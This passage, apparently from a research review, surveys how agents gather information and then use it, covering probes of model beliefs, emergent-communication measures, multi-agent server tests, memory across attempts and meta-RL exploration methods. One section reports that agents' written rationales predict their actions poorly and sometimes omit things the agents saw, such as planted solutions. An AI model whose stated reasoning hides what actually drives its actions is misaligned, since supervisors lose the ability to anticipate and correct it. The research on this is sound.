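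The reply is convincing about lost payoff, since a better decision-maker would have earned more from the same information. It is less convincing as evidence that the model had reached the right conclusion. The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers for about 2,600 games, so a probe may do some of the inference itself. To check, they trained the same kind of predictor on the raw game record instead of the model's activity. This predictor did badly at identifying the opponent's type, but it predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. The strategy is close to a simple count of past actions, and it is what the payoff comparison uses, so the probe may have been counting actions rather than reading a conclusion the model had reached.

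Another of their results suggests that models can choose actions without using the belief that probes decode. Probes identified the opponent's type least accurately in the hardest inference task, yet the larger models chose the best action more often there than in the easier tasks. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the history and the payoffs, without first inferring the opponent's type.

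### Predicting an action from a rationale

People who supervise agents often read an agent's rationale to predict what it will do. In these experiments, a correct conclusion was weak evidence that the right action would follow. After a correct UCB calculation, Gemma pressed the optimal button 21 per cent of the time. It pressed the best button it had already tried 58 per cent of the time, so a supervisor would have predicted its actions better by expecting that choice than by relying on its calculations.

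A rationale helps predict an agent's action only to the extent that a different rationale would have led to a different action. The tool study tests this by comparing steps where the model had judged every result useless with steps where it had judged an earlier one useful. When Qwen3-32B knew its limit on actions, the difference was 0.00, so knowing which judgement it had made did not help an observer predict what it would do at a given step. For the smaller models, the number of actions left was a better predictor of when they would answer.

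The statement in the rationale closest to the action is probably the best guide to what the agent will do, even when an earlier statement is more accurate. Gemma's scores favoured an untried button, but its last sentence named green, and it pressed green. Claude ordered nothing, which a reader could have predicted from its remark that the units in transit would last for weeks, but not from its diagnosis of a congested port. The rationale cannot help when it omits something that should affect the action, such as the planted solutions that agents saw but did not mention.

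A supervisor who expects an agent to make a mistake still has to know whether it will do too much or too little. Claude correctly diagnosed a congested port but ordered too little, while DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a canal closure but ordered too much. The most useful evidence is a record of what that model has done after similar conclusions. GPT-5.4, for example, tends to identify a freight spike without locking in a rate.

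When a conclusion should always lead to the same action, a developer can have a program choose the action instead of the model. Zhang and colleagues' program could find the agent's judgements by searching its written reasoning for keywords, and for three of the four open models this worked almost as well as asking for them separately. Someone must still decide in advance which action each conclusion should lead to. The limit of five useless results suited tools that recovered within three failures, but when tools took longer to recover, it could make an agent give up just before they began working again.

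## Information passed to another agent or saved for later

When an agent sends its findings to another agent or saves them for a later attempt, one agent produces the information and another uses it, or the same agent does both at different times. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. The recipient can ignore useful findings, or attend closely to findings that contain nothing useful.

### Messages that nobody uses

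Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied agents that could send each other symbols with no agreed meaning. The agents had to work out through reinforcement learning whether to use the symbols, and for what. The paper has a term for each side of the exchange.

A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it sees or does. If m is the sequence of messages it sends, o the sequence of its observations and a the sequence of its actions, this means that

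p(m, o) ≠ p(m) p(o), or p(m, a) ≠ p(m) p(a).

A receiver shows positive listening if at least one message m changes its behaviour:

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0.

Here π(o, m) is the receiver's policy when it observes o and receives m, 0 is a blank message, and the bars denote the distance between the resulting courses of action. Neither definition requires the communication to be beneficial, so an agent that reports the colour of the wallpaper counts as signalling, and an agent that avoids the lit door in the ten-door game counts as listening.

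A small game shows how one agent can send useful information that another fails to use. Two players each walk through a left or a right door. Before each round, both see a sign that reads "same" or "different", each half the time. Both earn 1 if their doors fit the sign and 0 if they don't. The sender tosses a coin to pick a door, sends L or R to announce it, and walks through it. One receiver ignores the message, always goes left, and earns 0.5 a round on average. Another takes the sender's door when the sign reads "same" and the other door when it reads "different", and earns 1 every time.

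Researchers often measure communication by speaker consistency, the mutual information between the sender's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

In the door game, L occurs with left half the time and R with right the other half, so SC = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. This is the maximum with two doors, and it is the same for both receivers because the formula includes nothing about the receiver. Lowe and colleagues found that most measures in use had this limitation.

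One existing measure, instantaneous coordination, uses the receiver's action instead of the sender's. It still fails here because it pools all the rounds. After L, the attentive receiver goes left in "same" rounds and right in "different" rounds, so it chooses each door equally often after each message, and the score is 0.

Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The researcher takes one round, holds fixed everything else the receiver sees, and substitutes each possible message in turn. This gives the receiver's probability of each action after each message. Multiplying by the sender's probability of sending that message gives

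p(a, m) = π_receiver(a | o, m) × π_sender(m | o),

and CIC is the mutual information calculated from these probabilities within the round, then averaged over rounds. In a "same" round, changing L to R moves the attentive receiver from left to right, which gives 1 bit. A "different" round also gives 1 bit.

| Receiver | Reward per round | Speaker consistency | Instantaneous coordination | CIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
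| Always goes left | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the message and the sign | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The formula gives a CIC of 0 when the sender would send only one message in a given round, because that message has probability 1. This happens even if the receiver would have responded to a different message. Giving every message equal weight avoids this problem.

### Signals that arise by accident

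The agents that Lowe and colleagues trained behaved like the first receiver. In each round, both agents saw two tables of random payoffs, one for each player, exchanged messages, and then chose actions at the same time. The tables had 2, 4 or 8 actions per player. Speaker consistency was far higher than for random messages, and in the smallest game one agent clearly announced its next action. Yet changing a message almost never changed what the other agent did. With two actions, CIC was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of games, and with eight actions in 99.9 per cent. (The minimum they print is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, though by the formula it should be 0.)

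To find out why the agents signalled, the researchers trained them again under altered conditions. The table gives speaker consistency, in natural-log units.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead of the real ones | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

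When random messages replaced the sender's, its choice of message could not affect anyone's reward, but the messages it produced were just as informative about its actions. This happened because one set of layers fed both the action output and the message output. To choose good actions, those layers had to sort situations by the action that suited them, so even an untrained message output tended to give different messages for different actions. Using separate networks for actions and messages removed most of the effect.

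The receivers didn't necessarily lose much by ignoring the messages. Each agent could see the other's payoffs as well as its own, and the researchers could predict an agent's action about as well without its message as with it. Listening would therefore have done little to improve even an ideal receiver's predictions, whereas a receiver that ignores the message in the door game loses half the reward. CIC can't distinguish these cases because it measures only whether a message changes behaviour. Finding out whether it should requires comparing rewards. Lowe and colleagues advise training agents from scratch with and without a channel, since a network trained with one may do badly without it simply because the blank input is unfamiliar.

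### Separate incentives for signalling and listening

A sender and receiver can get stuck, with one sending noise and the other ignoring it, because neither gains by changing alone. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues tried to get communication started by giving each side its own training incentive on top of the task reward (*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

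The speaker's incentive is based on the mutual information between its message m and its history x, everything it has observed and done so far:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The speaker scores well if it uses many different messages overall but is predictable in any one situation. Training directly for this quantity worked poorly, so the researchers rewarded a high H(m) and a moderate H(m | x), usually about half its maximum.

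The listener's incentive is the difference that messages make to its choice of action:

Σₐ |π(a | x) − π(a | x′)|,

where x′ is the listener's history with all messages removed. In the door game, a receiver that always goes left scores 0. The attentive receiver would go left half the time without messages, so it scores |1 − ½| + |0 − ½| = 1. A receiver that picks the wrong door every time also scores 1, although it never earns anything. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of satisfying either incentive are useless for the task. They wanted only to get the agents to start using the channel, so that the task's own reward could take over.

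In the first task, the speaker and listener each saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the digits. Without communication, the listener could be right one time in ten. In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. Each condition had 50 runs. A run counted as successful in the first task if the final reward was above 0.2, and in the second if it beat the best of 50 runs without a communication channel.

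| Incentive | Successful runs, digit sums, per cent | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt, per cent | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 | 12.5 |
| Signalling only | 98 | 84 | 14.2 |
| Listening only | 88 | 64 | 13.9 |
| Both | 100 | 94 | 15.1 |

Each incentive worked by giving the agent it wasn't applied to something to learn. While the agents trained on digit sums, the researchers calculated how much a perfect listener could gain from the current speaker's messages, and how much a perfect speaker could gain from the current listener. The listener's potential gain rose first with the signalling incentive, while the speaker's rose first with the listening incentive. Without either incentive, both potential gains stayed low throughout training.

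A third incentive, which rewarded the speaker for influencing the listener, succeeded in none of the 50 runs on digit sums. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a speaker can maximise its influence with messages unrelated to the digit it sees.

In Treasure Hunt, the researchers also checked that the messages caused the listener's behaviour. They took over the channel and kept sending the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel. In a typical successful run, the listener then reached that tunnel in 36 time steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the channel alone. But these agents had learned a poor code. The finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there, leaving the listener to search the other three. The agents met both definitions of communication, even though they did not send most of the useful information.

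### When one agent's discovery could help the rest

Language-model agents share a language, so they don't need to invent signals. But they can still fail to find information the others could use, or to act well on information one of them has found. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested for both failures in a simulation with 16 agents and two servers.

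Each agent had four rounds to complete one job. In each round, it could try server A, try server B or wait. B could process two jobs a round. A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered with a capacity of six. If too many agents chose the same server, a lottery decided whose jobs went through. All the agents read the same status report, but it was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A's capacity as zero in the last two rounds. The agents could not message one another.

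To test discovery, Ezaki and colleagues had a program send every agent to B for the first two rounds. The twelve agents that still had jobs to finish then chose freely. The test used GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 with two layouts of the status report. Some agents got only the basic instructions, and others also got a 73-word reminder of the rules about report times and admission. Across these conditions, no agent chose A in any of the 1,152 decisions.

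Other agents got a 69-word explanation that A might start out unavailable, recover once to a capacity of six, and then stay available. The text didn't include a recovery time or an instruction to try A.

| Model | Report layout | Chose A with basic instructions or reminder, per cent | Chose A with recovery description, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Compact | 0 | 0.7 |
| Luna | Expanded | 0 | 58.3 |
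| Haiku | Compact | 0 | 1.4 |
| Haiku | Expanded | 0 | 99.3 |

An agent that joined the other eleven at B had a one-in-six chance of success, so trying A was the better choice for any agent that thought A was at least 17 per cent likely to have recovered. Agents without the description had little basis for judging that chance, and avoiding A may have been reasonable for them. That reason doesn't apply to agents that had both the description and the compact report. The compact report listed both servers' capacities with a single observation time. When the researchers gave each server its own timestamp and changed nothing else, the share of agents trying A rose by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku. This suggests that agents failed to explore partly because they didn't use the report's age.

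The description also helped when agents made every decision themselves. Given the compact report and a count of recent requests, Luna missed 61 per cent of deadlines under basic instructions, 52 per cent with the reminder and 7 per cent with the description. Here the compact layout did not stop the description from helping, perhaps because these agents could retry A after an earlier failure and see whether anyone's request there had succeeded.

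To test whether agents would follow a discovery, the program sent one agent to A in the third round and the other eleven to B. The agent's job at A succeeded. Nine agents then had one decision left. Only half the groups saw a record of the success at A. All the groups in the table had the recovery description.

| Model | Report layout | Chose A without record, per cent | Chose A with record, per cent | Missed deadlines without record, per cent | Missed deadlines with record, per cent |
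|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Compact | 8 | 74 | 39 | 10 |
| Luna | Expanded | 27 | 98 | 29 | 18 |
| Haiku | Compact | 24 | 100 | 30 | 19 |
| Haiku | Expanded | 26 | 100 | 29 | 19 |

Haiku shows the gap between making a discovery and using one most clearly. With the reminder instead of the description, none of its agents had tried A in the discovery test, but all of them chose A once they saw that one request there had worked.

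When all nine agents followed the discovery and went to A, six jobs were finished and B went unused, although the servers together could have finished eight. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have done better at B, where it was certain to succeed, than at A, where its chance was six in nine. Telling Haiku that nine agents remained made no difference.

We can divide the two lost jobs between production and use. The nine agents had identical information and couldn't see one another's choices, so their best strategy was for each to choose A with a probability of about 74 per cent, which would complete 7.4 jobs on average. The shortfall from 8 to 7.4 is a loss in production, because no agent had information about which server it should take. The shortfall from 7.4 to 6 is a loss in use, at least if the agents knew the capacities and how many agents remained.

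Ezaki and colleagues then tested five models. When shown the record, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs. The benefit of the record also varied between rounds of testing. In the five-model test, many Luna and Haiku agents chose A without seeing the record, and showing it hardly changed the number of jobs they completed.

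Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised completions from 6.0 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered Sol's completions to 5.1 and raised Gemini's only to 5.5. A random number contains no information about the servers, and an ideal decision-maker that could randomise for itself would not need one. Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini because they led agents in the same situation to choose differently. Haiku kept choosing A whatever number it received.

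### Notes from one attempt to the next

An agent that attempts a task repeatedly can pass information to its later attempts. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents learn this way, using 20 new text games with hidden and often odd rules. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The agent plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each, and what it carries forward depends on its set-up. Half of the games stay the same each time. In the others, the characters, objects or layout change but the rules don't.

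The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of a reference score, which in most games was the best possible score, and gave the hardest games triple weight. In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61 and peaked at 80, GPT-6 Astra averaged 56 and peaked at 76, and GPT-5 Mini averaged 22 and peaked at 34. The average human participant peaked at 44. Counting only the top scorer in each game, out of 21 to 30 participants, the human peak was 84.

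To compare ways of saving experience, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed what it carried forward. The table gives average scores.

| Carried into the next attempt | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 | 30.5 |
| Complete record of earlier attempts | 48.0 | 48.2 | 37.3 |
| Lessons written after each attempt (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 48.8 | 34.4 |
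| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewritten prompt and a program that tracks the game (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 51.3 | 31.8 |
| Procedures taken from successful attempts only (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | 37.8 | 28.9 |

Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal reader would never do worse with the complete record than with a summary made from it. Real models can do worse with the complete record, because a summary may remove the need for steps they do badly. The complete record gave the best results with GPT-5 Mini and tied for the best with Kimi K3, but two of the processed forms beat it with Opus 5. Each figure comes from three trials per game, and results typically varied by two or three points between trials, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Saving procedures from only the successful attempts helped little or not at all compared with saving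 nothing, perhaps because much of the evidence about the rules was in the failed attempts. Memory still helped more here than in the Task2Quiz experiments, where adding a memory system did not reliably improve results.

Saved information can fail to improve a decision even when it is correct. In a game called Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. In one run, Opus 5 recorded that actors and scholars must not have adjoining rooms and that guests with lanterns must not have the room with the mirror. It then gave each guest whatever room was safe at that moment, which left no safe room for the last actor. The notes contained the rules it needed, so the failure came from applying them one guest at a time. Afterwards it wrote that it should reserve rooms in advance, and it changed its plan. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed,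 so Li and colleagues treat the new plan, rather than the score, as the evidence.

A wrong note can do more lasting damage, because it can stop an agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. In GemForge, the player fuses gems into more valuable ones. After one failed fusion, Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when the best possible score was 791. In another run, Opus 5 used EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt between attempts. The agent had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. A later version of the prompt forbade fusing any second- or third-tier gems, which ruled out combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. Its scores over five attempts were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83.

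In these GemForge runs, the agent followed its notes. The problem was that it had recorded one failure as a general ban. If it had recorded only that jade with opal makes slag, the note would have been just as short and would not have ruled out other fusions.

A note can also record what worked but not why. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini noted that it should always serve the dish at the same position on the menu, even though the menu changed every time and the king had both accepted and rejected dishes at that position. By contrast, in a game about winning over a series of bosses, Opus 5 worked out which objects on a boss's desk went with which preferences, so it could often choose well for a new boss without testing. In one attempt, it scored the maximum of 137, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67.

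Li and colleagues warn that such cases illustrate possible mechanisms and don't measure how often those mechanisms occur. They add that the jade and opal case does not establish that condensing experience into rules explains why EvoTest and the complete record differ in average score. Some cases, including Haunted Inn, draw on attempts that did not count towards the scores.

### The same split in children's memory

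Psychologists who study children's memory named a similar split long before these agents existed. John Flavell and his colleagues asked why young children remember less than older ones when trying to memorise something. One possibility was a production deficiency, in which a child could use a memory strategy but doesn't do so unprompted. A textbook from Lumen Learning gives the example of a child who knows how to write a list but doesn't think to make one before a family holiday. The alternative was a mediational deficiency, in which the child does use the strategy but can't benefit from it as an older child would.

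Prompting the child can separate the two. In *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children*, researchers showed pictures to preschoolers and encouraged them to rehearse. The children talked to themselves under their breath, both while they saw the pictures and in a period afterwards. Rehearsing in that later period helped them recall the pictures. This favours a production deficiency, since the children could benefit from the strategy once prompted. Schmied and colleagues used the same reasoning when they made Gemma press every button before letting it choose.

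Patricia Miller and her colleagues studied what they called a utilization deficiency, in which children use a suitable strategy without prompting but get little or no benefit from it. A grant summary on Grantome describes a task for observing this, in which a child faces 12 small doors with a drawing behind each and has to remember where six of the drawings are. The efficient strategy is to open only those six doors. Preschoolers tend to open all 12 and recall poorly. According to the summary, there should be an intermediate stage in which children open the right doors but remember no more than before.

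In *What causes a memory strategy utilization deficiency?*, Miller, Seier and colleagues (1994) found evidence for two causes across three studies, the first with 83 children in kindergarten and first grade. Some children did not relate the task to what they knew about familiar events. Others did not link selective looking to a second strategy, naming what they saw. Another explanation, from the Lumen Learning textbook, is that a new strategy itself takes up memory until it becomes automatic.

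A utilization deficiency differs slightly from a use shortfall. A child who opens the right six doors has seen everything she needs. If she forgets the drawings before the test, even an ideal decision-maker could not answer from what remains in her memory, so the loss counts as a production shortfall, like the wrongly copied door number in the ten-door game. Naming the drawings would help her store them. She has a use shortfall only if she remembers the drawings and still answers wrongly.

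## Why training both steps together can stall

An agent that is bad at both producing and using information has to learn both, and the most direct way to teach it is to reward only the final result. But this training improves a policy in small steps, so it can stall for the same reason that the ten-door agent gained nothing from one repair.

Researchers have studied this obstacle most closely in meta-reinforcement learning, in which the kitchen robot explores first and cooks afterwards. Each trial covers one problem and consists of an exploration episode followed by exploitation episodes. Within a trial, the agent adapts only by remembering what it has seen. Over many trials, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's network so that it explores and exploits better on the next problem.

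In end-to-end training, a single network usually learns both to explore and to use what it finds, and the reward from later episodes is the only signal for training both. Liu and colleagues point out that learning each skill therefore depends on already having the other. If a robot finds the ingredients but can't yet cook, its reward is low, and training makes it less likely to look for ingredients again. But it can learn to cook only in trials where it has found them. At the start of training, the robot is usually bad at both, so it may settle on behaviour that needs no information.

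### A bandit with eight actions

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that has one action per episode. Suppose there are eight actions and eight equally likely problems. In the exploitation episode, the action with the same number as the problem gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. In the exploration episode, action 8 reveals the problem's number, and the others reveal nothing.

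The agent keeps a table of estimated values. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one of the eight actions at random. It values an exploratory action by the reward it expects to earn afterwards. After an uninformative action, any final choice is right one time in eight, so the agent learns to value such actions at about 0.125.

After action 8, the agent sees the problem's number but doesn't yet know what to do with it. It has to learn separately for each problem which action earns the reward, and its estimate for a problem stays at 0 until it happens to choose correctly. Once it has learned k of the eight problems, it values action 8 at about k/8. Action 8, the only useful action, therefore looks better than the useless ones only after the agent has learned two problems.

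Until then, the agent takes action 8 only by chance. With ε = 0.1, this happens with probability 0.1 ÷ 8, or once in 80 exploration episodes. (With |A| actions, it happens once in |A|/ε episodes.) If the agent then guesses at random, it is right one time in eight, so it needs about 640 trials on average to learn its first problem and another 730 to learn its second. Once action 8 has the highest estimate, the agent takes it in 91 per cent of trials, 73 times as often as before, and learns the remaining problems much faster.

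Liu and colleagues also proved a result for longer episodes, in which one particular sequence of actions reveals the problem and another earns the reward. They bounded the average number of episodes an agent needs before it is certain to prefer the revealing sequence from then on. With n possible sequences and n problems, this average is at least of the order of n³ log n for RL², the standard end-to-end method, and at most of the order of n log n for their own method, DREAM. The ratio of these bounds is n², and n grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. With eight actions, n² is 64 for sequences of one action and 4,096 for sequences of two.

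RL² takes so long because the agent has to pick both the revealing sequence and the right final sequence in the same trial, and do so for every problem. With n = 8, an agent choosing at random succeeds in one trial out of 64, and needs about 1,390 trials on average to succeed at least once on all eight problems.

The proof covers agents that learn with tables rather than neural networks and explore entirely at random (ε = 1). In simulations, less random exploration made DREAM faster and RL² slower. The example is also extreme because one sequence reveals all the information, the others reveal none, and a nearly correct final sequence earns no reward. Partial clues or partial rewards would give end-to-end training a signal to learn from.

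### Learning to use information before finding it

DREAM avoids the circular dependence by giving the exploitation policy the information it needs during training, before the exploration policy can find it. Each training problem has an ID, which can be any label, such as a serial number for each kitchen. An encoder turns the ID μ into a code z, and the exploitation policy u acts on the code. The encoder and the policy train together to maximise

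E[ V_u(z; μ) ] − λ I(z; μ).

V_u(z; μ) is the expected return of u on problem μ when u is given z. I(z; μ) is the mutual information between the code and the ID, and λ is the weight of the penalty on it. This penalty makes the encoder drop information that does not help earn reward, so two kitchens with the same food in the same places but different wallpaper can share a code.

The exploration policy learns to collect a record τ that reveals the code. To measure this, a decoder q estimates how probable each code is, given the record so far. The reward for a step is the improvement in that estimate:

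r = E[ log q(z | τ after the step) − log q(z | τ before the step) ] − c,

where c is a small charge that discourages needless steps. In the eight-action bandit, a decoder with no information gives each problem a probability of 1/8. Once it has learned to read what action 8 reveals, it gives the right problem a probability of 1, so action 8 earns log 8, or about 2.1, minus c. The agent gets this reward however badly it exploits. Watching a screen of random numbers would only cost it c at each step, because the numbers don't help to predict z.

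On a new problem, the agent has no useful ID. It explores, the decoder turns its record into a code, and the exploitation policy acts on that code. To prepare for this, the exploitation policy uses the decoder's code in every other training trial.

Liu and colleagues prove that optimising these objectives perfectly gives the same return as knowing the problem from the start, if the exploration episode is long enough to recover everything relevant. This condition matters because the exploration reward measures the amount of relevant information, not its value. If Howard's bidding company had time to learn only one quantity, the reward would not necessarily be higher for learning the rival bid than for learning the company's own cost, though knowing the rival bid is far more valuable.

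### What DREAM learned

Liu and colleagues designed tests in which exploring well requires different behaviour from exploiting well. In one grid world, the agent has 20 steps to reach one of four possible goals. Four coloured buses each go near a different goal, and their destinations change between problems. Grey buses are never useful. DREAM learned to ride three of the coloured buses while exploring and to work out the fourth destination by elimination. It then took the right bus to the goal.

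Two end-to-end methods, E-RL² and IMPORT, ignored the buses and walked, which was no better than the best policy without exploration. A third, VariBAD, reached the same result after about three million steps of training, although DREAM learned the best behaviour within one million. The end-to-end methods failed in the same way when the grid contained a map that showed every bus's destination. When the researchers removed the penalty on I(z; μ), DREAM wasted its exploration on the grey buses.

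In a cooking task, the agent had to find out what was in three fridges. E-RL² only sometimes looked, and its return was 3.8 times lower than DREAM's. IMPORT could solve the task when given the problem's ID but not when it had to rely on its own exploration, so it had learned to use information it couldn't obtain. IMPORT and DREAM both train with IDs, so the IDs alone do not explain DREAM's success.

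A 3D task shows why an agent might stop exploring. A sign behind a barrier reads "blue", "red" or "green", and the agent has to collect an object of that colour. The right object earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. An agent that hasn't read the sign and guesses among the three colours loses a third of a point on average, so it does better by touching nothing. But once it has learned to touch nothing, reading the sign no longer changes its reward. All the end-to-end methods ended up with near-zero reward in this way, and only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign.

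These are small tests, with three training runs per method, and the researchers built them to expose this weakness. DREAM also needs problem IDs in training. A problem can have more than one ID, since DREAM did equally well when each problem had three and the researchers picked one at random each time. But the agent has to meet the same problem repeatedly to learn what its ID stands for, so DREAM is better suited to training in a factory with numbered kitchens than to training on tasks that are all different.

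### When exploring costs reward

Exploring takes time in these tests but doesn't lower the agent's score, because only the later episodes count. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, study agents whose reward counts in every episode. Exploring may then mean giving up reward now, and it raises total reward only if the agent reliably exploits what it finds. An untrained agent doesn't exploit reliably, so exploring lowers its total reward, and it learns during training to stop exploring. It then has no discoveries to learn to exploit.

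One test puts the agent in a dark grid with hidden rewards, each between −4 and 2. The rewards average −1, but a third of them are positive, and those average 1. A first visit to a reward therefore lowers the agent's total by 1 on average. If the agent then returns only to the positive rewards, it gains an average of ⅓ per episode for each reward it tried, so it needs more than three later episodes to come out ahead.

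An agent that explores in the first of ten episodes has nine chances to return to a good place, and exploring is worthwhile only if it does so on more than a third of them. A less reliable agent is right to stay put, just as the ten-door agent that used lamps poorly was right not to buy one. But it then gets no practice at going back.

The First-Explore method trains two policies that share most of one network. The exploit policy tries to get as much reward as possible in a single episode, given the record of earlier exploration. The explore policy gets credit when the exploit episode that follows beats every earlier one, and it isn't penalized for the reward it gives up while exploring. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward, which they can do without retraining either policy.

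The table gives average total rewards. It has no bandit results for VariBAD or HyperX because both did badly even on an easier version of the bandit. HyperX is an end-to-end method with a novelty bonus that fades during training.

| Test | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 100 presses | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – | 5.2 |
| Dark grid, ten episodes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
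| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

In the bandit, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give 0 on average, though the best of them usually gives much more than 0.5. Four of the five RL² agents learned to choose only the first option, which earned them a total of exactly 50. When Norman and Clune lowered the first option's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and earned a high total, even though the change had only removed reward. This is good evidence that the guaranteed reward, rather than the difficulty of bandits, had stopped RL² from exploring.

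First-Explore also earned more than two rules designed for bandits, UCB (116.8) and Thompson sampling (123.3). In the maze, where most objects the agent could touch carried a penalty, every RL² and VariBAD agent learned to spin on the spot. First-Explore scored 0.47, fairly close to the upper limit of 0.64.

First-Explore removes the penalty for exploring, but the explore policy still learns from what the exploit policy achieves. Exploring already carries no penalty in the eight-action bandit, but action 8 would earn no more credit than the others if the exploit policy couldn't yet use the revealed number. First-Explore therefore addresses only part of the problem DREAM was built for, although it needs no problem IDs. Norman and Clune don't claim that it trains efficiently. They suggest starting with easy problems, where random exploration finds enough to train a basic exploit policy, which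 can then be used to train better exploration.

The explore policy is also short-sighted, because it gets credit only for the next exploit episode. Training doesn't reward it for finding a key in one episode so that it can search a locked room in the next. The policy could be dangerous too, because it ignores its own losses. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries out a recipe in someone's home without regard to the penalties for damaging the kitchen or endangering people.

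### A separate policy for seeking novelty

A novelty bonus gives an agent a reason to explore before it can exploit anything. But if a single policy pursues both the bonus and the task reward, the bonus can distort its final behaviour. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) therefore train two policies on the same task. The exploration policy maximises the task reward plus λ times a novelty bonus. The exploitation policy learns from the experience the exploration policy collects, but maximises only the task reward.

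The experiments tested this on two kinds of task. In DeepSea, the agent has to keep moving right across a grid to reach a reward in the far corner, so seeking novelty leads it towards the reward. In Hallway, the agent has to walk to a goal and then stay there, but a novelty bonus encourages it to keep moving.

The table compares average returns over training for A2C, a standard learner. The bonus in both columns is larger for states the agent has visited less often.

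| Task | One policy | Two policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 × 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepSea, 20 × 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, goal 20 cells away | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, goal 20 cells away, 20 more beyond it | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away, 30 more beyond it | −0.06 | 0.22 |

Using two separate policies instead of one helped in three of the harder hallways, where novelty and reward favour different actions, and hurt in two of the grids, where they favour the same ones. This pattern makes sense, but it is not a general rule, because with another kind of bonus, two policies did much worse than one in the hallway with the goal 30 cells away and nothing beyond it. Some of the two-policy learners reached high returns in up to 40 per cent fewer episodes than the best single-policy learners.

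The more consistent benefit was that the size of the bonus mattered less. On a small DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled learners did nearly as well as possible for almost every value of λ between 0.01 and 100, while the single-policy learners were more sensitive to λ. In a small hallway, the advantage was slight, and no method learned much when λ was very large or very small.

The exploration policy doesn't have to be good at the task. When Schäfer and colleagues trained it on the bonus alone, it never earned high returns in DeepSea, but the exploitation policy still learned to solve the task from the exploration policy's experience. In the harder Hallway task, the exploitation policy's performance suffered because the two policies behaved too differently.

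### Training language-model agents to explore

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, a method that trains a language-model agent on several attempts at the same task in a row. The agent gathers experience in early attempts and adapts in later ones by reading the record of earlier attempts, while its weights stay fixed during the sequence. This is end-to-end meta-reinforcement learning with a language model in place of a small network.

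Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, add a separate reward for information. Their method, EAPO, has the agent write three things at each step: a plan for what to explore, a memory of what it has found, and an action. The total reward is the task reward, which depends only on final success, plus half of a reward for correct formatting, plus an exploratory reward:

R_explore = max{ q(e, m | s), γ² q(e, [m, s′] | s) }.

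Here s is the current state, such as a phone screen, e is the previous plan, m is the memory, and s′ is the state that the action reveals. A second model, q, estimates the probability that an agent that succeeded from s had that plan and memory. The formula compares the scores for the memory with and without s′, and multiplies the score with s′ by γ² because the agent needs extra steps to look and come back. With γ = 0.9, s′ has to raise the score by more than 23 per cent to earn any extra reward. If the score is 0.4 now and would be 0.7 with s′, the reward rises from 0.4 to 0.57.

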